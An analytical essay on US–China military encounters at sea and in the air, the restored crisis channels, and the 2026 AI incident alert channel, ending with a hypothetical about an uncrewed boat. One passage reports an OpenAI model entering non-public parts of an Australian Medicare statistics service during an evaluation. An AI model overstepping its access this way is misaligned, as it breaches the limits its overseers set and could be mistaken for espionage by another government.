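Several people at the forum asked Li about the incidents after his speech on 4 June. When John Chipman, the head of IISS, pressed him, Li said that China already had codes for the sea and air with many countries, and asked why "all those incidents happen in areas near China, not areas near other countries". He said the best prevention was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. "What's the point in going there?" he asked, adding that in China "we always say, mind your own business", according to Breaking Defense's *'Mind your own business'* (2023).

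He also said China had no problem with "innocent passage" but had to stop others from using it for "hegemony of navigation", NZ Herald reported. He denied that the American and Canadian voyage was innocent passage.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coastal baseline. The ships must keep moving and must not threaten the country's peace, good order or security. A ship that practises with weapons or collects intelligence loses the right. These conditions apply because the territorial sea belongs to the coastal state. Farther out, in the exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources, but foreign ships keep the freedom of navigation they have on the high seas.

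The Taiwan Strait is roughly 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so a broad corridor down the middle lies outside the territorial sea even if one counts both shores as Chinese. Chung-Hoon and Montréal used that corridor, according to the US Navy's statement in Seawaves' *HMCS Montreal USS Chung-Hoon Joint Transit of Taiwan Strait*. If so, Li was right that the ships were not in innocent passage, but they did not need to be.

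China does not claim the whole strait as territorial sea. In June 2022 its foreign ministry divided the water into zones, including an exclusive economic zone, and said that China had sovereign rights and jurisdiction there. It also said that the law of the sea has no category of "international waters". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not use the phrase, but American officials use it for everything beyond the territorial sea. The two governments' underlying disagreement is over what a foreign navy may do in the economic zone. China and several other states argue that the zone gives them more than economic rights, as the Naval Institute explains, whereas the United States treats it as open to warships. If, as Mountford said, the Chinese crews radioed both ships that they were entering Chinese territory, the crews claimed more than their foreign ministry had.

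Li's question about location was fair, because the United States operates near China's coast far more than China does near America's. Wang Wenbin, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cited reports of more than 800 close reconnaissance flights in 2022 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on June 7, 2023*, 2023). But Li overstated his case when he said that Chinese ships and aircraft "never go near other countries' airspace and waters". A Chinese balloon had crossed the United States four months earlier, and in his speech that same morning Li had boasted of sending 139 naval vessels on anti-piracy patrols to the Gulf of Aden.

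The ships' location explains why they met, but not why the destroyer came within 150 yards of Chung-Hoon. Montréal made the same voyage, and no Chinese warship came closer to it than about 1,000 yards, which Mountford considered safe. The Chinese navy could evidently object to a foreign warship in the strait without nearly hitting it. When Breaking Defense asked Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, about Li's remark, he said that countries may disagree about freedom of navigation, but their militaries still have to behave safely when they meet.

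### The RC-135 intercept

A similar incident had occurred in the air on 26 May, while the Pentagon was still waiting for China's answer about the Singapore meeting. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM Statement on Unprofessional Intercept of U.S. Aircraft over South China Sea* (2023), a Chinese J-16 fighter flew directly in front of an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea and forced it through the fighter's wake turbulence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the American plane appears to shake in the released footage. Pilots call the manoeuvre "thumping", and it can disturb the other aircraft without contact.

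The rules for aircraft gave the American crew less protection. The COLREGs do not govern aircraft in flight. In September 2015 the two defence ministries added an annex on air encounters to their 2014 memorandum, but, as The Diplomat noted, crews have to follow its rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive off a reconnaissance plane could thump it and still claim to have complied.

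The two encounters happened eight days apart, in areas under different PLA theatre commands, the Southern and the Eastern. This makes it less likely that a single reckless captain was responsible and gives some support to Paparo's view that the orders came from above. On 5 June an NBC reporter asked Wang whether foreign ships and aircraft should now expect such treatment as the norm. Wang repeated the Chinese delegation's question about why the incidents all happened near China.

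## The channels restored since 2023 and the first one for AI

### The return of the talks

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, three weeks after Li lost his post. They agreed to restart the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the MMCA meetings, calls between theatre commanders and contacts between senior military leaders. General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, held the first call on 21 December with General Liu Zhenli, head of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. The policy talks followed at the Pentagon in January 2024, and an MMCA group met in Honolulu in April. Because the arrangements already existed, they began working again within weeks of Xi's agreement.

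Austin and Dong Jun spoke by video in April 2024 and met for 75 minutes in Singapore on 31 May, at the forum where Li had refused to meet a year earlier. Relations were still tense, as China had held large exercises around Taiwan the week before. But Austin secured practical steps he had wanted from Li, including plans for the theatre commanders to talk and for the crisis communications group to meet by the end of the year. China's Southern Theatre commander and the head of US Indo-Pacific Command spoke by video in September.

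Dong did not attend the forum in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 China sent a delegation from the PLA's National Defence University in his place, so Dong and Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, first spoke by video call in September 2025, more than three months after that year's forum. They met in Malaysia on 31 October. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" problems.

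The Eastern Theatre Command, whose ships had encountered Chung-Hoon, also became easier to reach. Its commander, General Yang Zhibin, led the Chinese delegation to a 2026 conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, where the delegation met American representatives bilaterally, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Aquilino had asked for two years to meet Yang's predecessors, without success.

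### The unsigned memorandum

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed eight numbered items, then added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's one-page statement gave few details.

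The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed "additional channels" and faster ways to communicate. Ten days later, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi described the talks as an exchange on how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), and neither report mentions anything being signed.

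Negotiators were still trying to finish the text before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing them. If so, Beijing was now waiting for Washington, a partial reversal of their roles in 2023. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting produced a promise to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship. Neither government had announced a signed memorandum by early December.

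The MMCA meetings, meanwhile, were running on schedule. Officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules of behaviour for encounters and chose topics for 2027. With two sessions a year, naval officers would discuss an encounter like Chung-Hoon's in private within about six months, whereas in June 2023 they had no session scheduled.

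### Whether encounters became safer

The Pentagon's 2023 annual report on China's military counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It also counted about 100 incidents involving allies and partners. The category includes close approaches, reckless manoeuvres and the release of flares near an aircraft, as well as near collisions. The figure of 180 excludes encounters at sea, such as the pass across Chung-Hoon's bow.

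In 2024 American officials said that dangerous intercepts of US aircraft had fallen since the Woodside summit. They gave no total to compare with the 180, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say how large the decline was.

The dates give little support for crediting the talks. The two-year count of incidents begins almost a year before China cancelled military contacts in August 2022, so it includes months when officers and ministers were still meeting. The published total has no monthly breakdown, so it cannot show whether incidents became more common after the talks stopped.

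A political decision in Beijing could also have produced both changes. Admiral Paparo believed that Chinese crews had orders to be aggressive. If so, Xi or his commanders could have relaxed those orders in the same weeks that they let the PLA take calls again, as part of one effort to improve relations before a summit. The calls would then have been a sign of improving relations rather than the reason the pilots became more careful.

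A fall in intercepts could also reflect fewer American flights, or flights farther from the coast. Chinese officials cited more than 800 close reconnaissance flights in 2022. At that rate, 180 intercepts over two years would be roughly one for every nine flights, although the two figures come from rival governments and may not count the same things.

China's behaviour towards American allies, which are not part of the restored US–China channels, did not improve in the same way. A Chinese fighter released flares near an Australian patrol aircraft in February 2025. That August, a Chinese destroyer chasing a Philippine coast guard ship collided with a Chinese coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea.

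If talks helped, they most likely did so through the MMCA, because an officer who expects to explain a manoeuvre to foreign counterparts has some reason to avoid it. But that effect would build slowly over several sessions, and the first session after the break took place months after the summit.

### The case for and against another line

The historical record supports scepticism about hotlines. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Chinese leaders did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Both were the kind of emergency hotlines are meant for. A new line would also not change the rule, described by Morris and Marcrum, that PLA officers need the Party leaders' approval before they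 speak in a crisis.

Karson and Koh, who work on AI policy, draw a different lesson from the same failures. They want a line with a narrow technical purpose that officials would use routinely, so that an emergency message would not be the first in months. They would also keep it in civilian agencies, because governments are especially quick to cut military contacts when relations worsen. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to acquire "a habit of talking".

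Written notifications might partly solve the problem of Chinese officials needing permission to communicate. The United States and Russia have exchanged formatted messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers since the Cold War, and the State Department runs the American center. If Chinese leaders approved a standard form in advance, an official could fill it in and send it without getting each sentence approved. The official would still need permission to admit that something had gone wrong, which is probably the harder part of the problem.

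Karson and Koh acknowledge another American worry, that China would demand concessions in return for taking part. They answer that China has less reason to bargain if it fears the same accidents. There is some evidence that it does. Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to address the risk that AI could escape control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

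### AI talks from Singapore to Shenzhen

AI was a side topic in Singapore in June 2023. After Austin's speech, the forum's chair asked him about AI, quantum computing and uncrewed vehicles, and Austin spoke mainly about the military capabilities they offered. He said arms control talks with China could start "as soon as they answer the phone". None of the four principles that Li set out the next day dealt with emerging technology.

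The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on it. They did not meet again in that format before Biden left office, but in Lima on 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provided no way to check compliance and no line for reporting an accident. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless credits cooperation on AI with "modest progress in reducing nuclear risks", at a time when the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired without a successor.

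Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that the talks would give Washington a better view of China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to be careful in them.

In September, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation could leave either capital with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reported that they proposed, among other measures, a hotline for incidents involving autonomous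 AI.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, at the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

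The two governments gave the arrangement different names. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to the text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China called it the AI Dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese list of outcomes used "AI" throughout. The difference may be only branding, but it would matter if American officials read "super intelligence" as covering only the most advanced models while Chinese officials expected warnings about any AI system.

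The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so civilians run it, as Karson and Koh had recommended, though they suggested the foreign ministries as hosts. Disputes also arise over trade. In August 2022, China cancelled military talks in response to an American step it disliked. On 16 November the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI three days later, though this is only one case.

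### What the AI incident channel is so far

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, the governments had published little more. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The governments have not published a format for the messages either.

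The threshold will be difficult to set. The same article noted that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, so this one would probably not count. But if the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing who found an American model inside it, with no warning from Washington, could easily have taken it for espionage. A threshold based only on damage would miss cases in which the main danger is that one government misreads the other's intent.

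Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department staff the US side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. The foreign ministry would staff the Chinese side, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Diplomats would carry the messages and technical staff would interpret them. The messages would be voluntary and factual, and the two sides would argue about blame elsewhere. These are outsiders' proposals from before the September agreement, and neither government has publicly adopted them.

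It is also unclear whether the promised November session took place. The governments had announced no date for a separate session by 17 November, and neither had reported one by early December. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials may have counted that conversation as the next exchange. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear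 weapons, but it leaves "major" undefined.

### An uncrewed vessel near a warship

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat is crossing the Taiwan Strait at night, 1,000 yards from a Chinese destroyer. That was roughly the distance Montréal's captain considered safe in 2023. The boat's navigation software misreads the destroyer's movements, and the boat turns towards it at 20 knots. If the destroyer stays still, its captain has about a minute and a half to respond before the boat hits it.

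In 2023 the bridge radio worked because each ship had a crew to use it. Here the destroyer's crew might call the boat and get no reply, or reach an operator ashore who has lost the connection and cannot steer it. The captain would have to decide whether to turn away or shoot without knowing whether the boat was broken or attacking. No message between capitals could arrive in time to help with that decision. It might help with the next one, when Chinese commanders would be deciding whether to fire on other American vessels nearby. For that, the American message would have to convey:

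- which vessel it is, with its last known position, course and speed
- that nobody ordered the approach, and what the operators think went wrong
- whether the boat carries weapons or explosives, and whether it can use them without a human command
- whether anyone can still stop it, and how soon
- what the Americans want the destroyer to do, including whether they accept that its crew may disable the boat
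- whether other vessels use the same software, and what the US Navy is doing with them
- when the next message will come, and from whom

The second item is the most important and the hardest to believe, because an attacker would also blame a malfunction. Chinese officers would have more reason to believe it if they saw the Americans stop the boat's sister vessels or order them away. Earlier messages between the two sides about smaller faults would also help, because the Chinese staff would know what a truthful one looked like.

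The AI incident channel may be the wrong place for this warning. Bessent described it as a way to report incidents involving each government's advanced models, and a patrol boat's navigation software may not count as an advanced model. If civilian agencies run the channel, the American official sending the warning would first have to get the facts from the Navy, and the Chinese official receiving it would have to pass it through the PLA to the ship. The military memorandum would suit the warning better, provided the memorandum authorizes duty officers on both sides to send and answer such warnings without waiting for their leaders.
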